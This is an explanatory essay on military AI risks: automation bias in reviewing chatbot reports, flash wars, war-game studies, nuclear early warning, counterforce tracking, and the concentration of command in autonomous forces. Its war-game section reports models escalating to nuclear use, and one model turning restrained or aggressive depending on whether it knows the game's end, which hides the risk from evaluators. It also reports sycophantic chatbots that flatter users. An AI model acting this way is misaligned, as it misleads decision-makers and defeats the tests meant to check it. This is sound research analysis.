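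With ten times as many reports, the number of dangerous ones that get past reviewers rises from five to 50, even if reviewers catch the same share of errors. If they also have less time for each report and catch only 80 per cent of the errors, 200 get through. To keep the number at five, they would have to catch 99.5 per cent.

A better AI system helps, but perhaps less than one would hope. In the last row, the system makes a fifth as many serious errors, but twice as many reach commanders because reviewers have got used to it being right and catch only half of them. Nobody has measured whether military reviewers relax this much. The calculation only shows that we can't tell from the AI's accuracy alone whether the whole process has become safer.

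Adding a second reviewer is an easy remedy if the two reviewers err independently. Two people who each catch 95 per cent of errors would together miss only one in 400, so in the original case a bad report would get through once in every 40,000. But if the second reviewer checks the report with the same chatbot, both may miss the same error, and the extra check adds almost nothing.

According to TechRadar, the Pentagon has said that more than 1.3 million personnel entered tens of millions of prompts into its in-house platform, GenAI.mil, within five months. Even 20 million would be about 130,000 a day. Most of these prompts presumably concerned routine office work, and it is unclear whether GenAI.mil was the tool used in the ship case, according to The New Republic's *U.S. Nearly Started Another War After Military Used AI to Write Report*. Still, the Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026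 aims to give all three million staff access to such models. Officials told CNN that the US government has no single standard for checking what these tools produce.

Very few uncaught errors would lead to a war. Suppose, again for illustration, that one in 100 leads to an operation against a rival power and one in 100 of those operations leads to war. If the table's totals were monthly, the starting case would carry a yearly risk of about 0.6 per cent, and the hurried case, with 200 uncaught errors a month, would carry a risk of over 20 per cent. Nobody knows the real fractions, and if either were a tenth as large, both risks would be roughly a tenth as large. The ratio between the two risks depends less on these assumptions than either risk does, and a defence ministry changes that ratio when it speeds up the work without strengthening review.

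### How readily do people accept a machine's advice?

What share of a machine's errors reviewers catch depends on how they treat its advice. The most relevant large experiment is *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), by the political scientists Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn. They recruited 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China, with samples chosen to represent each country's population.

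Participants had to decide whether an aircraft in an image belonged to their own side or to an adversary. After they gave a first answer, some received a recommendation, which they believed came from either a human analyst or an AI system. Everyone could then change their answer. Horowitz and Kahn recorded both answers, so they could see when a recommendation had changed someone's mind. They also varied the difficulty of the task and whether they described the adviser as highly competent or less so.

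The results depended on how much people knew about AI. Those with the least knowledge and experience were slightly averse to the machine's advice. People who knew a little were the most prone to automation bias, and the tendency levelled off among those who knew the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare the pattern to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people with slight knowledge of a subject overrate their grasp of it. The difficulty of the task, people's general trust in AI and how competent the adviser was said to be also affected the results.

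This is a problem for armed forces that are introducing AI quickly. A short course and a few months of daily use could move staff from mild suspicion into the group that accepts AI advice too readily. Several sources raised a similar concern with CNN, according to Outlook India, saying that younger analysts were more likely to trust AI tools without enough scrutiny. However, age is only a rough indicator of knowledge, and the sources were giving impressions, not measurements.

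The experiment's participants were members of the public who looked at pictures with nothing at stake. The advice they received was a simple identification, whereas a chatbot also gives reasons, often in confident prose, which may make its errors more persuasive. Professional analysts have training that the participants lacked, but they also work under deadlines. The study is good evidence that knowledge of AI affects how people use its advice, but much weaker evidence of how often an intelligence officer would accept a false report.

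More recent research on chatbots supports this. Defense One (2026) describes a Wharton business school study in which users of language models spent less and less time checking the results and relied on them even when they knew the results were wrong. The researchers call this "cognitive surrender". The article also cites Princeton research that found "sycophantic" chatbots, which flatter users, give people false confidence and strengthen their existing biases. This could matter a good deal in intelligence work, because an analyst who already suspects a ship may phrase the question in a way that leads the chatbot to agree.

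During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, a US Patriot air defence battery shot down a British Tornado jet and killed its two crew. The system had classified the aircraft as an incoming missile, and the soldiers had very little time to question it. This time pressure is especially severe for missile crews, because a real missile may kill them while they check. Nobody on the Chinese ship was about to attack, so the officials who examined the report could safely take the time to check it.

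### Could a "flash war" happen?

If people need time to catch mistakes, the worst case is a conflict that moves too fast for them to do so. Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who worked on the Pentagon's policy for autonomous weapons, describes such a conflict in his book *Army of None* (2018) and calls it a "flash war", after the "flash crashes" in financial markets.

His argument starts with two rivals that each give their machines secret rules for responding to threats. Each can test its own machines, but not how the two sets will behave together. During a crisis, one side's drone might move in a way that the other side's system treats as hostile. That system responds, the first side's systems respond in turn, and the exchange moves too fast for the people who are supposed to supervise it. Commanders then have to deal with a battle that nobody ordered, even though every machine may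 have followed its instructions correctly.

The best-known flash crash took place on 6 May 2010, and a joint report by two US regulators explains how it developed. An investment firm used an automated program to sell futures contracts worth about $4.1 billion. The program based its selling speed on trading volume, regardless of price. High-speed trading algorithms bought the contracts and quickly resold them to one another, which raised the volume, so the program sold faster. At one point these algorithms traded 27,000 contracts in 14 seconds, but their combined holdings barely changed. The Dow Jones index fell by nearly 1,000 points, most of it within minutes.

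The comparison fits how the trouble began well. No trading firm had planned a crash, and testing each algorithm separately would probably not have revealed the danger. Rival armed forces have even more to hide from each other than rival traders do, and perhaps a stronger motive to let machines react quickly.

The comparison with financial markets holds less well after a clash begins. Trades take place entirely inside computers, whereas ships and aircraft take minutes or hours to get into position and eventually run out of ammunition. A skirmish between drones could start in seconds, but a war between large states needs political leaders to commit more forces, and they would have some time to refuse. Cyber operations are the closest military equivalent to a market, since both sides' programs can act immediately and over any distance.

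However, Scharre emphasises that markets have protections that war lacks. In 2010 an automatic safeguard at the exchange stopped trading in the contracts for five seconds, and prices began to recover soon afterwards. The exchanges later cancelled the most absurd trades. In war, no neutral authority can pause the fighting, and deaths cannot be reversed. Regulators have added more automatic halts since the crash, but rival armed forces would have to agree with each other on any similar measures.

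A war game run by the RAND Corporation, a US research organisation, gives the idea limited support. In *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), Yuna Wong and colleagues describe a fictional crisis in East Asia in which human experts commanded forces with many autonomous systems. The speed of those systems led to inadvertent escalation. This was a single exercise with invented technology, so it shows that experts found such a sequence believable but is not evidence of how likely it is.

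A flash war is therefore possible, but for now it seems less likely than a slower failure like the one involving the Chinese ship, in which people controlled every step and still nearly made a grave mistake. One of CNN's sources said that AI lets people reach a bad idea faster.

### Language models in war games

A decision-support system could also give dangerous advice even when all its facts are right, by recommending force too readily. Researchers have tested for this with war games in which language models play national leaders in a crisis. Each player gets a scenario and a list of possible actions, and the game works out the consequences turn by turn.

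An influential early study, *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024) by Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues, put language models in charge of fictional nations. In each game, eight nations run by copies of the same model chose among 27 actions, from peaceful negotiation to a nuclear strike, over 14 simulated days. Another language model described the results of each day's choices. The team tested five models (GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude 2, Llama 2 and an unrefined version of GPT-4) in three scenarios, which began with an invasion, a cyberattack or no conflict.

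All five models escalated at times, in ways that were hard to predict, and they tended to build up arms against one another. In the scenario without an initial conflict, GPT-3.5's score on the team's escalation scale rose to about two and a half times its starting value. Nuclear strikes were rare. The most alarming behaviour came from the version of GPT-4 without the additional training that makes a model follow instructions and avoid harmful output. Its justification for one nuclear strike was little more than that it had the weapons. No sensible ministry would choose that version as an adviser, so its results are better evidence of the value of the additional training than of what would happen in military practice.

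Rivera's study had no human players, so it is hard to tell whether the models were unusually aggressive or the scenarios would have led anyone to escalate. Max Lamparth and colleagues addressed this in *Human vs. Machine* (2024). They had 214 national security experts play through a fictional crisis between the United States and China in teams, and had several of OpenAI's GPT models simulate teams in the same crisis.

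Humans and models agreed considerably on the broad course of action but differed significantly on particular actions, and the models could be more aggressive. A model that chose directly for a team behaved differently from one that first wrote out a discussion among the team's members. In those discussions, the imaginary players agreed with each other far too easily. Giving them extreme characters, such as a pacifist or an "aggressive sociopath", made no significant difference. A commander who asked such a model for a range of views might therefore get the same view repeated.

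These models are now several generations old. Kenneth Payne, a strategy scholar at King's College London, used newer ones in *AI Arms and Influence* (2026). He set GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash against one another as leaders of two nuclear-armed states, in 21 games totalling 329 turns. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, then sent a public signal and selected an action, which did not have to match the signal. The actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Payne also included accidents, which could make an action more severe than the model had selected.

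At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 20 of the 21 games. All-out strategic nuclear war occurred, but rarely. No model ever gave way or withdrew, even when losing badly. At most, the models reduced the level of violence. Threats provoked escalation more often than compliance.

GPT-5.2 was restrained in open-ended games and lost all of them, but in games it knew would end on a fixed turn, it escalated sharply as the end approached and won three-quarters of them. An evaluator who tested it only without a deadline would have judged it safe, perhaps too passive. Real crises involve many deadlines, so this finding is arguably more useful to a defence ministry than the headline figure of 95 per cent.

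Critics question how much these games show, arguing that the models are playing a role. Their training data include novels, films and decades of writing on nuclear strategy, in which crises tend to become dramatic. A model that recognises the setting may simply continue the story, and it faces none of the consequences of a real war. The design of a game can also encourage escalation, since a contest with a winner and a loser rewards boldness and makes compromise look like defeat.

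The lack of real stakes is a serious weakness, but human war games share it, which is why Lamparth's comparison is useful. The role-play objection is less reassuring than it seems, because an officer who asks a model to act as a rival's general or a commander's adviser is also asking it to play a role. If the model then draws on dramatic stories, its advice could be bad for the reason the critics give.

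Instructions also affect how much a model escalates. In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025), Sebastian Elbaum and Jonathan Panter added two simple, non-technical measures to the design of an earlier war game and substantially reduced escalation. This reduction is probably the best evidence that the early results do not reflect a fixed property of the technology. Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict the use of language models in national security are premature.

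Elbaum and Panter's remedy does not settle the matter, because advice that improves with careful instructions may also get worse with careless ones. In *Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations* (2024), Aryan Shrivastava, Jessica Hullman and Max Lamparth repeatedly asked five models the same questions and let them answer in their own words instead of choosing from a list. All five gave inconsistent advice. For most of them, rewording a question without changing its meaning could alter the answer more than the randomness that developers normally build into a model's output. The remedy therefore requires somebody to write the right instructions in advance and make sure that tired staff officers use them.

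The age of the models is also a problem for both sides. AI companies have released more capable systems since Payne ran his games, and these may be more cautious or just better at winning. Twenty-one games among three models cannot show which. A ministry would have to test the model it uses, with the ministry's own instructions and under deadlines, and repeat the tests whenever the supplier updates it.

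These experiments also all leave out the arrangement that armed forces say they want, in which a model advises and a person decides. Horowitz and Kahn studied people who received advice on a simple task, while Rivera, Lamparth and Payne studied models that made the decisions themselves. A better test would put serving officers in a realistic crisis, with too little time and a chatbot that gives some deliberately planted errors, then count how many of those errors they act on. The case of the Chinese ship came close to such a test, but the Pentagon has not published the result.

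## Could AI weaken nuclear deterrence?

Nuclear deterrence works only if governments can retaliate against an attack and don't launch missiles without one. AI could interfere with both conditions. It could put false information into nuclear command and control, which might lead a government to launch when nobody is attacking. It could also help a rival find submarines and mobile missile launchers, and a government might then lose its ability to retaliate, or merely believe that it is about to.

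### AI in nuclear warning and command

Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, notes that nuclear forces have used automation since the 1960s, although the older systems don't learn from data. Nuclear forces have now begun to add systems that do. The Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons* reports that the American network for nuclear command, control and communications has more than 200 components, and that simpler forms of AI are already used in areas such as early-warning sensors. Decision-support tools may follow. In 2024 General Anthony Cotton, then head of the US command that runs the nuclear forces, said that AI could improve decisions, but he also called for research into the unexpected chains of failure it might cause.

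Less is known about Russia. *How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?* (Geist and Lohn, 2018) relays claims in the Russian media that Perimeter, the Soviet-era semi-automatic launch system, still exists and uses some kind of AI. These claims are hard to check from outside Russia. The study grew out of three workshops RAND held in 2017, at which experts on AI and on nuclear weapons considered the years up to 2040.

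AI could watch for missile launches, combine reports from many sensors or advise leaders on how to respond. A state could therefore let only people order a launch and still depend on AI for most of the information they use to decide.

Developers usually train AI on large numbers of real examples, but there has never been a nuclear exchange, so they would have to train any such system on simulated attacks. Horowitz thinks this raises the risk of hidden flaws, though Geist and Lohn point out that human officers have no experience of a nuclear exchange either. An enemy might also hack the system or feed it false signals.

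### How much should an alarm count?

Real attacks are so rare that most of the alarms from even a very accurate warning system will be false. Suppose the chance that an attack is under way on a given occasion is 1 in 10,000. The system detects 99 per cent of real attacks and gives a false alarm on 0.1 per cent of occasions without one.

In a million such occasions, about 100 are real attacks, and the system detects 99 of them. On the other 999,900 it gives about 1,000 false alarms. Only 99 of the roughly 1,099 alarms are real, so an alarm means about a 9 per cent chance of attack.

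This is an application of Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating a probability in the light of new evidence:

chance of attack given an alarm = (prior chance × detection rate) ÷ (prior chance × detection rate + chance of no attack × false-alarm rate)

All the figures are invented, since nobody knows the real ones, but changing them one at a time shows which matter most.

| Case | Prior chance of attack | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Chance that an alarm is real |
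|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1 in 10,000 | 99% | 0.1% | 9% |
| Perfect detection | 1 in 10,000 | 100% | 0.1% | 9% |
| A tenth as many false alarms | 1 in 10,000 | 99% | 0.01% | 50% |
| Same system in a grave crisis | 1 in 100 | 99% | 0.1% | 91% |

Reducing false alarms greatly increases how much an officer should believe an alarm, while improving detection barely changes it. The last row is more worrying because the system is no better than before, but its alarms are far more convincing because leaders already expect an attack. If that expectation comes from bad intelligence, such as a report like the one about the Chinese ship, the error makes a false alarm more believable.

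A second sensor helps a great deal if it fails independently. If a satellite and a radar each have the accuracy in the first row, the chance of a real attack rises from 9 per cent when one raises an alarm to about 99 per cent when both do. Most of this benefit disappears if both sensors feed the same AI model, because a single error by the model can then produce both alarms.

A more subtle danger comes from systems that give a probability instead of an alarm. The Irregular Warfare Center imagines a senior official receiving a model's estimate that a launch is 94 per cent probable, when nobody can reconstruct the model's reasoning. That figure could be badly wrong even if the model worked as it did in training. Suppose its developers trained it on simulated cases, half of which were attacks. Then 94 per cent means that the evidence is about 16 times as likely during an attack as at other times.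 But if the real prior chance of an attack is 1 in 10,000, the same evidence raises it to only about 0.16 per cent, or one in 640. A careful developer would correct for this, but the official couldn't tell from the number whether anyone had.

### What Petrov's doubt contributed

On 26 September 1983 the Soviet satellite warning system, Oko, reported that American missiles were on their way. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, the officer on watch, correctly told his superiors that the system had malfunctioned. Horowitz thinks nuclear war could easily have followed if Petrov had trusted the system.

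Petrov doubted the alarm partly because he understood how Oko worked and knew it could fail, as the Irregular Warfare Center points out. He also noticed that it showed only five missiles, and he expected a real American first strike to involve far more. In terms of the calculation above, the alarm deserved less weight than the system's technical accuracy suggested, because it did not account for how improbable a five-missile attack was even if Washington had decided on war.

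Petrov's good judgement in 1983 is weak evidence that people will reliably catch false alarms. He later said he had never been certain that the alarm was false, and another officer might have followed procedure and reported an attack. Even then, a launch might not have followed, because Petrov's job was only to report and the people above him might have had doubts.

The story helps identify what a human check needs. Petrov knew the system's weaknesses, had a reason for doubt that didn't come from the system itself, and could report a fault instead of an attack. AI could remove any of these. Horowitz worries that governments that trust their warning software completely may cut the number of watch officers. Those who remain may be more prone to automation bias, and it is hard to know the weaknesses of a model that its own developers can't fully explain.

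### The case for AI in early warning

AI might also reduce the danger. If it cut false alarms by 90%, an alarm in the example would be as likely to be real as false, and there would be far fewer alarms. Horowitz adds that software that recognises a launch sooner would give leaders more time to think. A machine might also prevent some of the mistakes that tired or badly trained people make.

He also doubts that armed forces would be as reckless as the pessimists assume. They test their systems strictly, and the difficulty of validating AI is already a major obstacle to the American military adopting it. Leaders also want to control escalation themselves, so they have little reason to hand that power to a machine. This is a good argument that they won't fully automate launch. It is less reassuring about warning and analysis, because leaders who want to keep control may still welcome software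 that they expect to give them better information.

To deter an attack, a state wants its retaliation to look certain, which encourages it to plan a launch before enemy missiles land. A state that plans to launch so quickly, however, may launch in response to a malfunction. Geist and Lohn suggest that more reliable warning could ease this long-standing trade-off by making that mistake less likely. But a government that believes it can predict exactly how a rival will react may take risks that uncertainty would have discouraged.

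They also describe a bolder idea, which they call "radical transparency". A state would share its AI adviser with its rival, so that both could see what the system would treat as grounds for escalation. The rival would then be less likely to trigger escalation by accident, but it could also deliberately go as far as possible without triggering it, or study the system for ways to trick it.

Trickery is also a serious concern for early warning. A state might discover a pattern of missile launches that its rival's software would classify as harmless. If it believed the rival would not notice an attack until too late, it might be tempted to strike first, even if that belief was wrong.

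The workshop participants agreed that the riskiest period comes just after AI makes a new capability possible, before its users understand its errors. Horowitz similarly expects people to trust a new technology too much at first and sometimes too little later. AI is therefore probably safest in warning systems as an extra check alongside older sensors, with people who can still read those sensors themselves. A single system that combined everything would be more convenient but would lose the benefit of separate systems making independent errors.

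### Could a first strike destroy every launcher?

AI threatens retaliatory forces when it is used to search for an enemy's weapons. Strategists call attacks on nuclear forces, rather than cities, "counterforce". A counterforce strike meant to disarm the enemy has to be almost perfect, because the enemy can fire back with any weapons that survive.

Suppose a country has 50 mobile missile launchers, and an attacker has a 95 per cent chance of destroying each one. On average, 2.5 launchers would survive. If the outcomes are independent, the chance that none survives is 0.95 to the power of 50, or about 8 per cent, so the attacker would face a 92 per cent chance that at least one launcher could retaliate.

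| Chance of destroying each launcher | Average number of survivors | Chance that none survives |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5 | 0.5% |
| 95% | 2.5 | 8% |
| 99% | 0.5 | 61% |
| 99.8% | 0.1 | 90% |

Raising the chance of destroying each launcher from 95 to 99 per cent can turn a strike that would probably fail into one that would probably succeed. Against a force of only ten launchers, a 95 per cent chance of destroying each one already gives the attacker a 60 per cent chance of destroying them all, so the danger is greatest for countries with small arsenals.

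The weakest assumption here is that each launcher's survival is independent of the others'. Suppose instead that one tracking network follows all 50 launchers, with a 95 per cent chance of working perfectly and a 5 per cent chance of failing completely. Each launcher still faces a 95 per cent chance of destruction, and the average number of survivors is still 2.5. But the chance that none survives rises from 8 per cent to 95 per cent, and in the remaining cases all 50 survive. Reality would lie between the extremes of full independence and total reliance on one network. AI probably moves it towards the latter, since one model can analyse the data on every launcher. Reliance on one model can also help the defender, because a trick that fools it may hide the whole force.

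It is a matter of judgement how many nuclear weapons must survive an attack to deter it. *Deterrence and Arms Control in an Era of Rapid Technological Change*, from the Japanese defence research institute NIDS, describes an optimistic school which holds that even a vulnerable arsenal deters strongly. On that view, no sane leader would accept even a 10 per cent chance of losing a city, let alone 92 per cent.

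The optimists may well be right about the attacker, but the defending government has to estimate its chance of losing each launcher without knowing the true figure, which its rival keeps secret. If it puts that chance at 99 per cent when it is really 90, it will believe that it is more likely than not to lose everything in a first strike, although the true chance of that is about one in 200. It may then disperse its forces, build more weapons or prepare to fire early. Geist and Lohn therefore argue that a tracking system needs only to look capable to be destabilising, and suggest that a system that nearly works may be more dangerous than one that does.

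### The debate over counterforce

The political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press make the best-known case that arsenals are becoming easier to destroy. They summarise it in a 2017 Belfer Center policy brief, *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age*. States have traditionally protected their nuclear weapons by putting them in reinforced silos, hiding them or keeping many of them. Lieber and Press argue that accurate missiles have made silos less safe, that better sensors threaten to expose hidden weapons and that cuts since the Cold War have left fewer weapons to find. AI is only one of several technologies that make these trends worse.

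Their accuracy figures give a warhead from an American submarine about a 9 per cent chance of destroying a hardened silo in 1985 and about a 90 per cent chance by 2017. They conclude that a plausible strike could eliminate 200 silos.

By the method used in the launcher example, one warhead per silo would leave about 20 of the 200 silos intact. Two per silo would leave two intact on average, with only a 13 per cent chance of destroying all of them. Three per silo, or 600 warheads, would raise that chance to about 82 per cent, provided the misses were independent and the silos still held their missiles when the warheads arrived. The claim is therefore believable for a very large nuclear power, but few other states could attempt such a strike.

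Hidden forces are harder to assess. Lieber and Press note that the American-led coalition had great difficulty finding mobile Iraqi missiles in the 1991 Gulf War, and that drones, radar satellites and ground sensors have since made such missiles easier to find. They also note that the United States followed every Soviet missile submarine at sea during parts of the Cold War, so submarines have been vulnerable before, even without modern AI.

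Geist and Lohn describe a RAND model of an attack on mobile launchers, which can move while the attacker's missiles are in flight. With a flight time of ten minutes, even an attacker that knew exactly where a launcher was when the missiles were fired would need three 475-kiloton warheads, or five 100-kiloton warheads, to be reasonably sure of destroying it. Fifty launchers would require 150 or 250 warheads. Accurate nuclear cruise missiles fired from nearby could destroy a launcher with one or two warheads, and from very close range even conventional weapons might be enough.

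Distance is therefore as important as intelligence in this model. AI may find the launcher, but the attacker still needs weapons near it, and the defender can watch for those weapons. Geist and Lohn suggest that states could agree to keep such weapons a certain distance away. The model also implies that an attacker's chance might last only minutes, which would press both sides to act fast.

Conventional weapons are especially important because a threat to use them is easier to believe than a nuclear threat. *Emerging Technologies and the Future of Strategic Stability*, which introduces the collection containing Horowitz's essay, warns that sensors, AI analysis and precise conventional weapons might together let an attacker endanger mobile nuclear forces without using nuclear weapons first.

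There are strong counterarguments. Horowitz argues that an attacker would have to track every launcher across a large country at the same moment, pass the locations to its weapons and strike before any launcher moved, all while the defender tried to hide them. In a RAND workshop, a group that included a leading specialist in deceiving AI systems thought that states could fool the software searching for their launchers, because most machine learning can be fooled in this way. Another group, made up mostly of nuclear experts, believed that AI could find the launchers.

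Decoys are a cheap way to exploit an attacker's poor data. If a country adds 150 convincing dummies to its 50 launchers, an attacker that can't tell them apart faces 200 targets. Some of the workshop participants doubted that even very advanced AI could separate real launchers from decoys by 2040. Reinforced shelters and tunnels can also help by hiding launchers between moves and forcing the attacker to use heavier weapons. But given how much weapon accuracy has improved, hardening seems the weakest countermeasure unless combined with concealment.

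The ocean itself is probably the best protection submarines have. Drones that follow submarines have to stay quiet for long periods on limited power, and radio waves barely travel through seawater, so a drone that finds a submarine can't easily report it. British and Chinese submarines have to pass through known narrow stretches of sea, where sensors on the seabed might detect them. Even there, Horowitz thinks an attacker would need so many sensors that better AI wouldn't be enough without advances in batteries and miniature electronics.

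AI Frontiers' *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* describes a scenario that would weaken this reply. By the mid-2030s, AI-assisted research might cut the cost of military hardware by 90%. A country with a lead in AI could then build sensors and weapons on a scale that now seems absurd, while its rivals struggled to produce countermeasures in time. The scenario is coherent, but it depends on factories and raw materials keeping pace with research. The weaker side would also see the construction and have some years to react.

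Nikita Lalwani, a former White House official, and Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment discussed AI and nuclear deterrence in an 80,000 Hours interview recorded in November 2025. According to the interviewer, Rodriguez, they believe that AI can't give any country total dominance as long as its rivals have a secure second-strike capability. If they are right, the ability to find nuclear-armed submarines could matter more to the balance of power than most battlefield AI.

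There is still little hard evidence for either side. Horowitz writes that it is difficult to make even a weak empirical claim about how AI will affect nuclear stability. No state has publicly demonstrated that it can track all of a major rival's submarines or launchers, though a state that could would have good reason to keep it secret.

### How fear of a first strike makes false alarms more dangerous

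A government that trusts its submarines to survive can wait after an alarm, because they can still retaliate if the attack is real. If the alarm is false, nothing happens. A government that expects to lose its forces has a reason to fire before the enemy's missiles arrive, relying only on its warning system.

*Pragmatic approaches to governance at the AI nuclear nexus* (2025), from the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, warns that a state may adopt launch on warning, the policy of firing when sensors report an attack, if it fears that AI is undermining its second-strike capability. It may also automate more of its nuclear forces. With only minutes to decide, a leader who gets an alarm with a 9 per cent chance of being real has little opportunity to find out whether it is false.

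Horowitz's main conclusion is that states more confident in their ability to retaliate will be less likely to integrate AI in dangerous ways. This is a prediction from theory, but some Russian behaviour fits it. Geist and Lohn report that Russia once relied on mobile missiles for safety, then returned to large missiles in silos because it feared that the United States might find the mobile ones. Since a silo might not survive an attack, the change made an early launch more attractive.

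The same fear probably lies behind Status-6, later named Poseidon, a Russian nuclear-armed underwater drone meant to get past American defences. It is unclear whether Russia has deployed it. Such a weapon might improve stability by assuring Moscow that it could always retaliate, but it would also carry a nuclear warhead with no one on board to notice a mistake. In 2016 a senior US Air Force general gave a similar reason for keeping a crew on the new B-21 bomber.

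Conventional war can also raise doubts about nuclear retaliation, since conventional and nuclear forces may share bases and communications. Kimball (2026), in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, warns that autonomous weapons might attack sites linked to nuclear forces and provoke a nuclear response. He writes that India carried out such an attack in its 2025 war with Pakistan. He presumably means the missile strike on Nur Khan air base in Rawalpindi, which is near the headquarters of the body that manages Pakistan's nuclear weapons. India described its targets as conventional, but the base's location may have mattered more to Pakistan's leaders than India's intention. It isn't publicly known whether AI helped choose the target.

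### What governments have promised about human control

Several nuclear powers have promised to keep people in control of nuclear use, but the promises cover different things.

The 2022 US Nuclear Posture Review, as Horowitz quotes it, commits the United States to keeping a "human in the loop" for "all actions critical to informing and executing decisions by the President" to begin or end nuclear use. The word "informing" makes this commitment unusually broad, because it includes some of the work that comes before the decision. In July 2022 the United States, Britain and France made a similar commitment in a joint paper submitted to a conference on the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the main agreement against the spread of nuclear weapons.

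When Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima in November 2024, they affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House statement quoted in BusinessLIVE's *Humans, not AI, should control nuclear arms, Biden and Xi agree* (2024). China's official summary made the same point. This was the first understanding of its kind between the two countries, but it mentions only the decision to use nuclear weapons, and they set up no process for implementing the understanding.

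In section 1638 of the annual defence act for 2025, quoted in a Federation of American Scientists memo, Congress stated that AI should not weaken the principle that carrying out a president's decision on nuclear use requires "positive human actions". This principle covers how people carry out the order, but it doesn't require anyone to check the warning that the president acted on.

| Commitment | What it covers | Form |
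|---|---|---|
| US Nuclear Posture Review, 2022 | Actions that inform or carry out the president's decision | Policy of one administration, which a successor can replace |
| US, British and French paper, 2022 | Much the same actions in all three countries | Political statement at a treaty conference |
| Biden and Xi, November 2024 | The decision to use nuclear weapons | Political understanding, reported by both governments |
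| US defence act for 2025 | Carrying out the president's decision | Statement of policy in law |
| Trump and Xi, November 2026 | Military decisions in general | Spoken understanding, described afterwards by a US official |

The last of these is recent and rather vague. After Donald Trump met Xi in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said they had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) explains that "SI", for superintelligence, is the Trump administration's name for AI. Bessent added that SI should not act autonomously in major military operations. China's state news agency, Xinhua, reported only that Xi had called for both countries to keep AI under human control. According to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military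 SI*, no written statement after the talks included the agreement.

This understanding covers more kinds of military action than the one in Lima, but it is less specific about nuclear weapons. It is unclear whether it replaces or adds to the earlier promise. On the same day, Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin issued a joint declaration that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought". The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reports that they also promised a dialogue on nuclear risks but set no date. The article does not mention any provision in the declaration on AI in nuclear command.

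In his 2026 essay, Horowitz writes that France, China, Britain and the United States have ruled out AI in key nuclear decisions. He does not include Russia, India or Pakistan. His summary slightly overstates the four states' commitments, since a promise to keep a human involved still allows AI to advise that human.

Even if all nine nuclear-armed states made such a promise and kept it, it would mostly protect the last step in a long process. A satellite detects heat from a possible launch. Software classifies it as a missile or something else, and further software may compare it with radar data. Officers summarise the result, and advisers present the leader with a few options. A mistake at any of these stages can leave the leader with only bad options, even though the leader still makes the final decision. Kimball expects that commanders under pressure may receive algorithm-generated lists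 of options that leave out the more creative ways to end a crisis. He calls keeping a human in the loop "necessary" but "insufficient", and points out that states haven't agreed on what it means.

Protecting the information would require more detailed rules. A government could insist that officers see the original sensor data as well as the AI's conclusion, that at least one source of warning stay independent of the model, and that every assessment include the system's record of false alarms. The Federation of American Scientists' memo recommends testing the AI together with operators who are tired, distracted or under pressure. It also proposes giving the Pentagon's AI office and its advanced research agency seats on the council that oversees American nuclear weapons.

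Kimball also recommends moving away from launch on warning, which would give leaders time to discover an error that the rules had missed. Russia is unlikely to make this change while it worries about the survival of its missiles. Rivals would also find it hard to verify any of these safeguards, because they depend on software and procedures inside highly secret facilities.

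## Could AI-run forces or AI-designed weapons cause mass deaths?

A handful of people control enough nuclear weapons to kill millions. Conventional forces are harder to misuse on that scale, because thousands of officers and soldiers have to go along with the order. Stefan Torges argues in *Single points of failure in military AI command* (October 2026) that AI could remove this protection. He published the paper with Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI.

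### How soldiers' judgement limits the damage

Torges describes an army as a network through which orders pass downwards. For example, a commander might order the army to take and hold an island. Officers at each level break this into smaller orders, until one crew is told to steer a ship to certain coordinates and another to prepare a landing craft. Everyone must normally obey, or the force would split into units working against each other.

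But a unit can question an order that doesn't match what it sees on the ground, carry out a reckless one slowly, or refuse one that is "manifestly unlawful". Torges calls this independence a safety valve, because troops don't automatically carry out a corrupt or mistaken order from the top. During the attempted coup in Moscow in August 1991, for example, officers of an elite KGB unit declined to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup soon collapsed.

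Torges overstates the point when he writes that no single mistake, hack or illegal order can cause a catastrophe in today's militaries. Nuclear forces are an exception, which he treats separately. Human soldiers have also carried out many coups and massacres. In Rwanda in 1994, soldiers, militias and ordinary civilians killed at least half a million people, mostly with simple weapons. The need for human cooperation doesn't prevent mass killing when enough people believe in it or are too frightened to refuse. But a leader must first win over or frighten many people, which takes time and may warn others.

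### How automation could remove the safety valve

The process starts with drones that fly alongside a crewed fighter jet, as in the US Air Force's Collaborative Combat Aircraft programme. One pilot directs several drones, whereas in the past each aircraft had its own pilot, who might have hesitated or refused. The next step is a lead drone that receives a general objective, such as suppressing the air defences in an area, and divides the work among the others, so the human directs only the lead drone. In principle, this could continue until one person commands an entirely autonomous force.

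Torges stresses that the risk rises well before that point, because it depends on how few people or systems control a decisive share of the force. Suppose, for illustration, that each command post has a 1 per cent chance per year of falling under hostile control, and that anyone who controls half the force can win.

| Command posts | Share of the force under each | Yearly chance of losing at least half the force |
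|---|---|---|
| 20, failing independently | 5% | Less than 1 in a trillion |
| 4, failing independently | 25% | About 1 in 1,700 |
| 1 | 100% | 1 in 100 |
| 20, all failing together through one software flaw | 5% | 1 in 100 |

The army loses an average of 1 per cent of its force in every row of the table. The rows differ only in the chance of losing a decisive share, and having twenty posts instead of one does not lower that chance if they all run the same flawed software.

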